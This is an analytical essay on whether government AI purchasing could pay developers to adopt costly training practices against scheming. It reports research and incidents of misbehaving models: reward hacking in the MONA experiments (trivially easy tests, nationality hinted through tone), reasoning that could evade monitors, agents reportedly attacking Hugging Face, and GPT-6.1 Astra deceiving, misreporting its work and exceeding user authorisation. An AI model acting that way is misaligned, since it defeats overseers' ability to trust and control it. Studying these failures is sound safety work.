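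Anthropic also refused mainly for reasons other than money. It told the Pentagon that removing the limits would undermine the purpose its founders created it for. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have signed, since the change cost nothing and the threatened losses were large. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Government buying power may well be enough to change most developers' terms of sale, but training a weaker model is a much bigger concession than changing those terms.

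The government also wanted fewer safety restrictions, which is the opposite of what the proposal requires. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. Their point also applies to training, because a developer has to adopt a costly training practice months before it sells the resulting model and would need some confidence that the government will still want the practice by then. The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's limits for more than a year before deciding they were intolerable.

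The appeals court's ruling could nevertheless help a government that did want safer training. If a secretary may exclude a supplier because its model might fail to cooperate in an operation, without showing that the supplier meant harm, then it seems the secretary may also exclude one whose model might be scheming. A future secretary could try to exclude developers who took no precautions against scheming. However, the dispute was about terms of use, and the court may narrow the ruling if it rehears the case.

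A ban probably also has a stronger indirect effect than a reward. A contractor that keeps using a banned model risks losing its government contracts, so it has a strong reason to switch quickly. If the government only preferred models trained in a certain way for its own use, the contractor would not risk those contracts by choosing a more capable rival for its private work. Rao's estimates reflect contractors' fear of punishment, so a government that offered extra business to careful developers should expect much less indirect demand than those estimates imply.

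The California ruling limits how far a government can lawfully press its contractors. Anthropic accepted from the start that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers and negotiate its terms, and its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) states that neither of its lawsuits sought to force the Pentagon to contract with it. Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to pick another vendor. But she struck down, among other things, the order that defence companies stop dealing with Anthropic even in work unrelated to the military. If her ruling stands, a government could require its suppliers to use compliant models on government work, but could not easily require this elsewhere. That would leave it with something like the narrow reading of the ban, worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Anthropic in 2026, without the fear that made Rao's larger figure possible.

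### The export restrictions of June 2026

The government affected Anthropic far more in June, when it acted as a regulator. The Commerce Department's export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 led Anthropic to disable both models for every customer. The company presumably could not identify permitted users quickly or reliably enough to keep serving them.

In February, Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms, lose its contracts and keep selling to everyone else. It could not refuse the export restrictions in June, because such restrictions have the force of law regardless of how much, if anything, the government buys from a developer. Anthropic lost all sales of the two models while they were offline. Its quarterly totals do not show how much revenue the restrictions cost before the department lifted them, since customers could switch to its other models.

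Unlike a buyer, a regulator can also impose the same training practice on every developer in its market, which would remove most of the capability penalty. Foreign rivals could still benefit, and the safer models might still be more expensive or less useful than they would otherwise have been. But export law is an awkward tool for this, because it gives the Commerce Department power over who may receive a model, and it is much less clear that the department could use it to dictate how a developer trains one.

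## How much revenue would a costly training practice cost a developer?

The revenue a government buyer would have to replace depends on how much capability a model loses to the training practice, how much computing or time the practice uses, and how many customers leave as a result. Researchers have measured some of the lost capability in experiments, mostly on small models. The best evidence on how many customers would leave comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's recent sales.

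### Keeping written reasoning readable

Developers keep a model's written reasoning informative mostly by scoring the model's answers and not its reasoning. If training penalised a model whenever its reasoning mentioned cheating, the model might learn to cheat without mentioning it.

Frontier models already seem to produce readable reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used a language model to grade other models' reasoning on legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer). Several frontier models scored well on both when solving difficult problems, so a promise to keep reasoning readable would have cost their developers little at the time. But the grades describe how models reason by default, and a model trying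 to evade monitoring might score much worse.

The practice would cost a developer more if rivals found a cheaper alternative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) lists compressed reasoning among the things that can break the link between what a model writes and what it does. Compression is tempting because shorter reasoning costs less to run. Anthropic spends about $15 on computing to serve its models for each $100 of sales, so if rivals halved their serving costs this way, Anthropic would forgo savings of about $7.50 per $100 of sales by keeping its models' reasoning uncompressed. That would hurt its profit margin, but it could still offer customers an equally good model.

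Developers may also be able to restore the readability of a model's reasoning late in training. Anwar and colleagues reward a model for reasoning that helps predict its output. In three models with degraded reasoning, this recovered most or all of the lost monitorability. However, the method trains on the reasoning itself, which developers have so far tried to avoid, and a badly chosen reward could do harm.

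The related experiments are also small. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) compares three training methods on open models with 4 billion to 24 billion parameters. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses basic Python exercises to check whether a similar reward causes an "alignment tax", a loss of capability from making a model safer. Businesses pay for much harder work, so a loss too small to notice on those exercises could still matter on a task that takes hours. No developer appears to have published what it costs to shield a frontier model's reasoning from training pressure.

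### Rewarding each step on its own

When a training task has many steps, a good final score also reinforces the early steps, including any that set up later cheating. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to prevent this.

Ordinary training favours the action that maximises the reward for the current step plus the expected rewards from all later steps. MONA replaces the expected later rewards with an approval score, which is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what actually happens. A model can still learn to plan ahead this way, but only by making plans that look sensible to the overseer.

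This matters for scheming because a scheme succeeds late, after a long period of apparently good behaviour. MONA gives the model no training reward for preparing the scheme. It doesn't remove aims the model picked up in some other way, and it doesn't stop one-step cheating.

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on two-step tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model. In the first task, the model wrote tests for a computer program and then wrote the program. Under ordinary training, it learned to write trivially easy tests. The MONA model scored lower in training but did better on a separate set of good tests, so MONA improved performance even though it lowered the training score.

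In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the right answer 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. The ordinary model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more negatively, and it scored better than an honest model could. The MONA model got about the best score possible without using nationality, which could be up to 30 percentage points lower than the score of a model that broke the rule. A customer who looked only at results might well have preferred the ordinary model.

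A simpler experiment in a simulated grid suggests that developers could choose how large a penalty to accept. The agent became more likely to cheat as training counted rewards further into the future, and somewhat inaccurate approval scores still produced good behaviour. But when the researchers based approval on simulated outcomes in the loan task, the cheating returned. The overseer has to judge each plan on its merits, which takes human or AI effort.

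Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to reduce performance in more capable systems. Their example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts first took it for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for current systems because they considered the risks still limited. That advice may already be out of date, since hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026. There seems to be no published measurement of how much MONA would reduce a frontier model's performance.

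### Safety training of reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of a capability penalty. The researchers trained open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, using either 1,000 short, direct refusals or 1,000 refusals with long written reasoning. They measured the models' accuracy on three mathematics and science tests, and how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

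| Version of the model | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| With safety training on long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| With safety training on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |

The short refusals made the model almost completely safe on this measure, but left it less accurate than it was before it learned to reason. The long refusals lowered accuracy by about 7 points and only halved the harmful answers. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so its drawback was almost entirely lost capability.

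The drop in scores varied a lot between models. Training on the long refusals lowered a second model's science score by only 1 point, but its share of harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. A third model lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suspect that the second model lost so little because the examples came from a closely related model. Some of the differences may be noise, because the hardest mathematics test has only 30 problems.

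Later work tries to reduce the loss of capability caused by safety training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that freezes the parts of a model most important for reasoning while it learns to refuse. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) selects training examples of moderate difficulty and uses rewards that a program can verify, aiming for no loss of general capability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier remedies reduced the loss to a slight one.

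These results are a poor guide to the commercial cost of preventing scheming. A model could be good at refusing harmful requests but bad at being honest about its aims, or the reverse. Every frontier developer also trains its models to refuse, so this training puts none of them far behind the others. Frontier developers are probably better at it, too. OpenAI reports that new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, significantly more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to get around its safeguards) than its predecessor. If the training reduced Astra's capabilities, the loss was small enough that Astra was still more capable than its predecessor.

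### Costs in computing and time

A developer can sometimes spend more on computing to avoid releasing a weaker model. Anthropic told investors that it earned $1.70 for every dollar it spent on computing in the third quarter, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's revenue rises 45% to $16.8 billion in Q3 ahead of IPO*. That is about 59 cents of computing per dollar of revenue. Serving customers accounts for roughly 15 cents, which leaves about 44 cents for training and research. A practice that raised the training and research bill by a tenth would cost Anthropic about 4% of its revenue, even if no customer noticed. Raising the bill for serving customers by a tenth would cost about 1.5%.

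At frontier scale, the only drawback a developer has reported from a costly training practice is delay. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks while it improved security, monitoring and alignment training. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted one of them on 28 August. Days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough to carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules.

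The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines models' results on many tests into one score, gives a rough way to convert delay into lost capability. According to Epoch AI, the research institute that compiles it, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a month's delay means a loss of about 1.2 points, and two weeks' delay about half a point, if the delay holds back the developer's next model by the same length of time.

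### Revenue per index point

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the index. If the relationship is smooth, each extra point goes with about 17% more revenue. A developer one month behind would earn 16% less, one three months behind 42% less, and one six months behind 66% less.

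The group wanted the ratio for a different purpose, to forecast when AI will automate coding. It warns that the ratio ignores other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and how much computing a company uses to serve customers. It also expects slower revenue growth from now on. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the group's median estimate of the current rate is fivefold to sevenfold a year. At that rate, with the index rising by about 15 points a year, each point would correspond to 11% to 14% more revenue.

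The ratio fits Anthropic much better than OpenAI. At 14 points a year, it implies that revenue should grow about 8.6-fold annually. Anthropic's run rate grew ninefold in 2025, from $1 billion to $9 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). OpenAI's only tripled in the year to August 2026, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion, although it was also releasing some of the best models.

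### Why the trend doesn't measure the cost of falling behind

While the capability index was rising, developers also launched new products and hired sales staff, cloud companies built more data centres, and businesses learned how to use the models. Any of these would have raised revenue, so the ratio includes some growth that capability didn't cause.

The trend also describes the effect of improvements in the best available model, which mostly enlarge the market. When models became able to write whole programs, companies started paying for work that no model could do before. If a developer falls three months behind, its models can still do nearly all of that work, but a rival's models do it better, so the revenue it loses depends on how many customers think the difference justifies switching.

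Far fewer customers could switch than the trend implies. A company that has built software around one model has to test and adjust it before moving to another, and the developer with the better model may not have enough spare computing capacity for everyone who wants to move. But most of Anthropic's customers have made no long-term commitment, and new customers have nothing to switch from. If buyers see the models as interchangeable, a developer whose model is slightly worse could lose most of its new business, a bigger loss than the trend suggests.

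The trend would be a better guide to the effect of a rule that held every developer back equally, because some new uses would arrive later and the whole industry's sales would grow more slowly.

Changes in the two companies' relative sales also suggest that the index leaves out much of what customers care about. In 2025 OpenAI earned nearly $3 for every dollar Anthropic earned, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning between 1.2 and 1.7 times as much as OpenAI, depending on the accounting method. If capability explained the whole reversal, with every 15 points multiplying revenue by ten, Anthropic would have had to gain 8 to 11 points on OpenAI, or seven to nine months of progress. That seems unlikely, because both companies were releasing frontier models throughout. Anthropic's success in selling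 to businesses, especially programmers, probably explains more of the reversal.

### Anthropic's third quarter

The closest thing to a real test came in the third quarter of 2026, when Anthropic's growth slowed to 47% over the quarter (45% on the leaked figures) and OpenAI's rose to nearly 50%. thezvi attributes Anthropic's slowdown partly to a "rough patch" in the practical quality of its models compared with rivals'. He says people disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, and were impressed by GPT-6 Astra. He also mentions customers' concerns about how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use its Fable model, and claims that people use AI less in the summer.

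There are other explanations too. Business Standard reports that Meta and Microsoft, both big customers, were using their own AI tools more, and that cheaper Chinese models were increasing competition. Anthropic also told investors that it had sharply cut its sales to customers who train their own models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation.

If Anthropic had added as much revenue in the third quarter as in the second, it would have earned about $18.4 billion, or $1.4 billion more than it did. Its price cuts account for about $600 million of the gap. If distillation made up 6% of second-quarter revenue and Anthropic halved it, that would account for another $350 million. This rough calculation leaves about $500 million, less than 3% of the $18.4 billion, that model quality could explain.

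The result depends heavily on what Anthropic would otherwise have earned. Some of its backers had expected annualised revenue above $100 billion by the end of the year, so they may have expected faster growth. If revenue would otherwise have grown by 75%, about half the second quarter's rate, the unexplained gap would be $2.3 billion, or 11% of what Anthropic would have earned. Weaker models therefore probably cost the company between almost nothing and a tenth of its quarterly revenue.

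Customers didn't move from Anthropic to OpenAI on a large scale during the third quarter. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined revenue was about 63% in both the second and third quarters. But quarterly totals would show little of a shift that began in September, when OpenAI started selling Astra. OpenAI's run rate rose by 70% between the start of July and late September, while Anthropic's rose by about 23% between late July and the end of October.

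Better models also explain only part of OpenAI's growth. The Information credits both its newer models and its products for businesses, and describes the quarter as a rebound from a slower period. Some of the new revenue may have come from companies that had never paid for a model before. Any shortage of computing at Anthropic would also have limited its sales, however good its models were.

### From a lag to lost revenue

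Suppose that two developers have equal sales and one of them falls behind for good. Total spending stays the same, but customers now spend *x* dollars on the better model for every dollar they spend on the weaker one. The developer that fell behind loses this fraction of its revenue:

(*x* − 1) / (*x* + 1)

If *x* is 1.5, for example, the developer loses a fifth of its revenue. It is unclear how quickly *x* grows with the gap. One convenient assumption is that *x* = 10^(*k* × *d* / 15), where *d* is the gap in index points and *k* is customers' sensitivity relative to the trend in the AI Futures Project's ratio. When *k* is 1 and the gap is 15 points, customers spend ten times as much on the better model as on the other.

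| Lasting lag behind rivals | Index points | Low (*k* = ¼) | Middle (*k* = ½) | High (*k* = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small: one month | 1.2 | 2% | 4% | 18% |
| Medium: three months | 3.5 | 7% | 13% | 49% |
| Large: six months | 7 | 13% | 26% | 79% |

The values of *k* are judgements. The middle one is below 1 because the trend includes growth that capability didn't cause, and because a plausible account of Anthropic's third quarter is consistent with a weaker response. If Anthropic's models were one to three months behind in practice, the middle column gives a loss of 4% to 13%, close to the 3% to 11% left unexplained. The true response would be weaker if some of that unexplained loss had other causes, as it probably did. It would be stronger if many dissatisfied customers hadn't finished switching by the end of September, which is possible. The high column describes a market where buyers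 treat models as near substitutes and change supplier quickly.

With more than two developers, the losses would be larger because customers have more alternatives. If five equal developers compete and one falls three months behind, its loss in the middle case rises from 13% to 20%. It could win back some customers by cutting prices, but that also costs money.

A one-off delay costs much less than a lasting lag. If a developer falls a month behind and catches up a month later, it loses 4% of one month's revenue in the middle case, or less than 0.4% of a year's revenue. OpenAI's two-week pause probably cost it even less, unless the delay carries over to every later model.

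Keeping reasoning readable probably belongs in the small row or lower for now, because frontier models already reason that way. It could move to the medium row if a rival got much better results with unreadable reasoning. Training with MONA, or only on short tasks, could carry a medium or large penalty, because businesses increasingly buy models to do long jobs on their own. Nobody has tested this on a frontier model, and the coding experiment at Google DeepMind suggests that some of the apparent penalty would be the loss of cheating that customers don't want.

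### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI gave up some revenue for safety in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming product. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

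GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier versions, which tended to give up when a task became difficult, a fault that OpenAI calls laziness. Customers would have liked this improvement. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between persistence and ensuring that the model did nothing unsafe or unauthorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said more generally, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a tradeoff." Lost persistence is the kind of penalty that a costly training practice might bring in a frontier model, but OpenAI has not said how much persistence it would have to give up to keep the model within its instructions.

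OpenAI hasn't put a figure on the lost revenue either. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so it lost only the extra sales that a better model would have brought. At a run rate of $50 billion, it earns about $12.5 billion in three months. If the new model would have extended its lead over rivals by one month, and a replacement takes three months, the table's small penalty implies a loss of about $275 million to $2.2 billion, with a middle estimate of around $550 million. Both the one-month lead and the three-month delay are guesses. OpenAI plans to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, so it can recover much of what it spent on development.

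Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the day the news came out, so OpenAI accepted the delay while a rival kept releasing models. OpenAI probably had motives besides safety. A model that misreports its own work could also drive customers away, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks. OpenAI had also said it wouldn't go public in 2026 because it wanted to deal with safety concerns first, PYMNTS reports. Releasing the model and then having to withdraw it might have cost more than the delay.

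## How large a penalty could government purchases offset?

A developer that refuses a government's condition on training loses its government sales, and one that complies loses some commercial sales. If both kinds of sale are equally profitable, the break-even penalty depends only on the government's share of the developer's revenue.

Call the developer's government revenue *G*, its commercial revenue without the practice *C*, and the fraction of commercial revenue that the practice would cost it *L*. Complying brings in *G* + (1 − *L*) × *C*, and refusing brings in *C*, so complying pays whenever *G* is greater than *L* × *C*. If *g* is the government share, *G*/*C* equals *g*/(1 − *g*), and the break-even penalty is

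*L* = *g* / (1 − *g*).

If government purchases make up 1% of a developer's revenue, they would offset a loss of about 1% of its commercial revenue. A 10% share would offset a loss of 11%, and a 30% share would offset 43%. Anthropic's share is probably about 0.3%, which would offset the loss of roughly one dollar in every 330 of its commercial revenue.

### From lost revenue to delay

The AI Futures Project's ratio, tenfold revenue for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives one way to turn lost revenue into time. If the index rises by 15 points a year, a developer *t* years behind earns 10^(−*t*) of what it would have earned at the frontier, and the break-even delay in years is

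*t* = −log₁₀(1 − *L*).

For government shares of 1%, 10% and 30%, that comes to about 1.6, 19 and 89 days.

These figures are only illustrative, because the ratio includes the growth of the whole market. The last column of the table instead uses the earlier model, in which customers switch between two equal developers, with customer sensitivity set to its middle value (*k* = ½).

| Government share | Break-even penalty | Lasting delay, using the ratio | Lasting delay, using the switching model |
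|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (Anthropic now, middle estimate) | 0.3% | Half a day | 2 days |
| 1% | 1% | 1.6 days | 6 days |
| 3% (top of the likely range for 2030) | 3.1% | 5 days | 20 days |
| 10% | 11% | 19 days | 71 days |
| 30% | 43% | 89 days | 290 days |

In the switching model, a lasting lag of one month costs a developer about 4.8% of its commercial revenue. That is slightly more than the earlier 4% because the index here rises by 15 points a year instead of 14. To offset the loss, the government share of revenue would have to be 4.6%, about fifteen times Anthropic's share today.

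The government purchases needed to offset a given percentage loss also grow with commercial sales. PitchBook's investor research report *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) calculates that a $965 billion valuation of Anthropic requires revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. Offsetting a 4.8% loss of that revenue would take government purchases of $17 billion to $22 billion a year from Anthropic alone.

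A one-off delay of a month costs much less, about 0.4% of a year's revenue. Government purchases on today's scale could offset most of the cost of one such delay each year, and could easily offset a shorter one like the two-week pause OpenAI took in the summer of 2026. But a practice that slows the training of every model creates a lasting lag, unless rivals adopt it too.

### Relaxing the assumptions

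The basic formula assumes that governments pay full price and attach the condition to everything they buy, and that nobody else adopts it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Break-even penalty at a 1% share | At a 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 1.0% | 11% |
| Governments pay half price | 0.8% | 9% |
| Governments add a 50% premium for compliance | 1.6% | 18% |
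| Indirect demand equals government purchases | 2.0% | 25% |
| Only half of government purchases carry the condition | 0.5% | 6% |
| Compliance doubles the developer's government sales | 2.0% | 22% |
| Allies join in and add a third to government purchases | 1.3% | 15% |

**Price.** The half-price row uses Anthropic's average serving cost of about $15 for each $100 of sales at list price. The discount lowers the margin per dollar received only modestly, from 85 cents at full price to 70 cents at half price.

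The discount could matter a great deal if serving costs were higher. PitchBook inferred from data on computing that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. At that margin, a service listed at $100 would cost $56 to provide, and Anthropic would lose $6 on every half-price sale. It would be better off without the customer, so the condition would give it no reason to comply. The 85-cent figure is more reliable because it comes from the accounts that Anthropic later published, but it is an average, and some agencies could cost more to serve. A developer short of computing capacity would also be hurt less by losing discounted government sales, because it could sell the same capacity to someone else at full price.

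Governments could instead pay extra for compliant models. If complying put Anthropic's models a month behind, the company would lose about $3.3 billion a year in sales and $2.8 billion in margin. Its government sales, about $200 million a year, earn around $170 million in margin, so a premium would have to supply the other $2.6 billion. Governments would then be paying about fourteen times today's price for these models. That would be only about 1.9% of federal technology spending, but most of it would be a subsidy, and a government willing to pay it might find a grant simpler.

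**Indirect demand.** Commercial sales that follow the government's choice count as if they were government sales, because a compliant developer keeps them and one that refuses loses them. If *i* is their share of total revenue, the break-even penalty becomes

*L* = (*g* + *i*) / (1 − *g* − *i*).

Anthropic's chief financial officer estimated that the 2026 ban put about 1.6% of revenue at risk on a narrow reading and about 16% on a broad one. The formula gives break-even penalties of 1.6% and 19% for those shares. In the switching model, the larger share would offset a lasting lag of about four months. But the actual loss was probably between 1% and 3% of revenue, and a reward would probably influence fewer contractors than the ban did.

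If some agencies or governments don't take part, the break-even penalty shrinks in proportion to their share of government purchases. In the middle estimate, OpenAI receives $170 million a year from governments, of which $60 million comes from American civilian agencies, states and cities. If the Pentagon exempted itself and allies stayed out, OpenAI's break-even penalty would fall from 0.4% to 0.15%.

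Doubt that the government will keep the condition in place also lowers the break-even penalty. A developer that saw a 50% chance of the condition lasting until its model was ready would halve that penalty. Developers have reason for such doubt. Tillipman notes that the federal government can end a contract whenever it finds that convenient, and GSA confirms that its new OpenAI agreement contains no spending commitment. A guaranteed minimum order would help, but agencies would have to commit the money before seeing the model.

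If only one developer complied with a condition on government purchases, it could win all the government business that the others gave up. Governments probably spend about $400 million a year on frontier models. Winning all of it would offset a loss of 0.6% of Anthropic's commercial revenue, or 1% of OpenAI's. If xAI sold $2 billion of Grok a year to commercial customers (it publishes no figure), the $400 million would offset a 20% loss. A strict condition might therefore attract the developer with the least commercial business to lose, while the market leaders ignored it.

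Getting every developer to comply voluntarily is difficult because each can gain by refusing, even if all the others comply. Suppose five developers have equal sales and the practice sets a model back by three months. In the switching model, a developer that adopts the practice alone earns about 21% less from commercial customers than if it had refused. If the other four have already adopted it, the fifth still earns about 20% less by joining them, because refusing would let it take customers from all four. When all five comply, the practice costs the group almost nothing, but government purchases must still outweigh what each developer would gain by refusing. A law that binds every developer removes that incentive.

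Joint buying with allies would help in proportion to their spending, which is probably about a third of American spending and could grow substantially. Grimm's *Getting frontier access* describes European Commission staff working with outdated models and suggests that new AI security institutes, such as the one Germany launched in June 2026, could bring frontier models into European governments. Because the institutes deal directly with developers, they might also be able to check whether developers meet a condition on training, which an ordinary purchasing office could not do.

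### A separate model for the government

Besides complying or refusing, a developer can train a compliant version for the government and leave its commercial models as they are.

Anthropic already sells a separate government product. *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes custom models that refuse less when handling classified material, understand defence documents better, and go through the same safety testing as Anthropic's other models. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) calls the version for classified networks "custom fine-tuned". Fine-tuning gives an existing model further training, which is far cheaper than building one from scratch. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic also called for the company to eventually design a prototype AI service specifically for the department.

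If the separate version costs *T* a year, the developer will never give up more than *T* in commercial profit, however much the government buys. With a profit margin of *m* on sales, the break-even penalty becomes the smaller of *G*/*C* and *T*/(*m* × *C*).

The current cost of a frontier training run is not public, but at its third-quarter rate Anthropic spends about $30 billion a year on computing for training and research. The table assumes that a separate version costs a thousandth, a hundredth or a tenth of that amount, and uses Anthropic's commercial revenue of about $68 billion and its 85% margin.

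| Yearly cost of a separate version | Break-even penalty at a 0.3% share | At a 10% share | At a 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million (fine-tuning) | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| $300 million (repeating part of the training) | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $3 billion (training from scratch) | 0.3% | 5% | 5% |
| No separate version possible | 0.3% | 11% | 43% |

At the government's current share of revenue, training a government model from scratch makes no commercial sense. Anthropic would give up the government's business rather than spend $3 billion to protect about $170 million of margin. Fine-tuning a model for the government does make sense, and Anthropic already does it.

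A separate model for governments becomes more attractive to a developer as the government share of revenue grows. If governments supplied 30% of revenue, they could in theory offset a 43% loss of commercial revenue, but a developer would build them a separate model long before accepting a loss that large. Buying more frontier AI therefore does much less to change commercial models than the basic formula suggests.

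The cost of a government version would recur, which makes the loophole somewhat less attractive. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The Pentagon and the cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. A developer that released three models a year would have to pay for three government versions or leave the government with older models.

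A cheap version would satisfy a sensible condition for some practices but not others. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests takes little computing. Rewarding each step of a task on its own, as MONA does, would require repeating the stage of training in which a model practises long tasks, and a new architecture would require training the model from scratch.

If the commercial model picked up its own aims during ordinary training, a cheap government version fine-tuned from it would probably inherit them, and the extra training might only teach it to hide them better. To protect itself, a government would have to require the practice from the stage at which scheming might begin. That would make a separate version more expensive, giving the developer more reason to apply the practice to its other models.

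Even an effective government version would leave a large risk in place. According to Financial Express, Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. A scheming model in that role could interfere with the training of later models, including the government's.

Governments could close the loophole by applying the condition to the whole company. *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends selecting developers for review instead of individual models. The proposed test would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million on computing for frontier training in the past year, or that earned at least $500 million a year from AI, and would count affiliates together to prevent evasion. The letter is about safety reviews, but a purchasing rule could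 use the same test. The break-even penalty would then return to *g*/(1 − *g*), which is still only 0.3% for Anthropic today.

### The case for purchasing power, and the doubts

Frontier AI developers receive almost none of the nearly $700 billion that the federal government spends each year on goods and services from outside contractors. Anthropic and OpenAI receive roughly $370 million from all governments, equal to about 0.05% of that total. Supporters of using procurement to regulate AI usually begin with the size of the government's budget. Polsky and Doty (2024), for example, cite the $700 billion figure in *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* and call purchasing possibly "one of the government's most effective AI regulatory tools".

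The $700 billion would matter more if the government told its contractors which models they could use on federal work. If contractors spent 1% of that money, or $7 billion a year, on frontier models, the break-even penalty for Anthropic and OpenAI together would rise to about 7%. The 1% is a guess, and some of the purchases would be of models that already meet the condition. But this is probably the most promising way to increase the government's influence without increasing its AI budget, and a rule limited to government work seems consistent with the California ruling on Anthropic.

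Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) says that the Pentagon is the government's biggest technology buyer, and that its contract requirements can become de facto rules and spread beyond military systems. They are most likely to spread when it is cheaper for a supplier to make one product than two. A security feature that commercial customers also like would spread easily, but if a required practice weakens the model, the supplier has a reason to keep the military version separate.

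Other proposals are less demanding. *The Federal Government's Power of the Purse* (Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird, 2024) calls for purchasing policies that support responsible use of AI, which mostly concerns how agencies use a product. Americans for Responsible Innovation would make federal contracts depend on a developer completing a pre-release safety evaluation and receiving approval. The evaluation could cover attempts to undermine oversight and "deceptive alignment", another term for scheming.

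Requiring an evaluation is a much better match for the government's small share of revenue, because an evaluation doesn't make the model less capable. If it delays one release by a few weeks, today's purchases could plausibly cover the loss. A scheming model might behave well during the evaluation, but the evaluation could still catch cruder deception, and the need to pass it might lead developers to take more care earlier.

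Tillipman objects that contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A reward is partly meant to work this way, since developers who don't want the business can decline, but it also leaves rivals free to sell a stronger model. She also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that at least one rival (he assumed xAI) would offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted. Under a safety condition, such a rival would help the government by showing that at least one developer will comply, unless its models were too weak to replace the leaders'.

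A more serious doubt is whether governments want the practice at all. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GSA then drafted a clause for civilian agencies' contracts that would forbid AI systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. Tillipman (2026), in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer*, agrees that the clause addresses real problems, including agencies' lack of authority to test models, but thinks it puts too much into one politically charged document.

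A later government could use the same powers differently. An article in Lawfare describes a hypothetical, more conventional president in 2029 who wants to be free to stop buying from xAI. A president with that freedom could also favour developers who guard against scheming. But the next president could drop that preference, leaving those developers with the weaker models they had trained in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to put its proposal into law because a new administration can easily reverse an executive order.

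Purchasing law may also be an obstacle. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that agencies most often buy AI under the rules for ordinary commercial products, on commercial terms. According to Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, those rules limit the government's ability to demand more than is customary in the market, and a costly training practice is almost by definition not customary. Keeping reasoning readable might be an exception, since the developers' own industry body already recommends some of what that requires. The Pentagon can also avoid those rules through its prototype agreements, under which the parties negotiate nearly everything. But that option is mainly available to the Pentagon, which currently seems less interested in the condition than other government buyers.

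Some supporters are counting on government demand to grow. *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that current trends suggest the US government will be slow to adopt advanced AI. That warning is partly out of date, because discounted deals have since made AI tools available to about 3.5 million federal employees. But access brings developers little revenue until agencies pay for heavy use, and commercial customers are also spending more.

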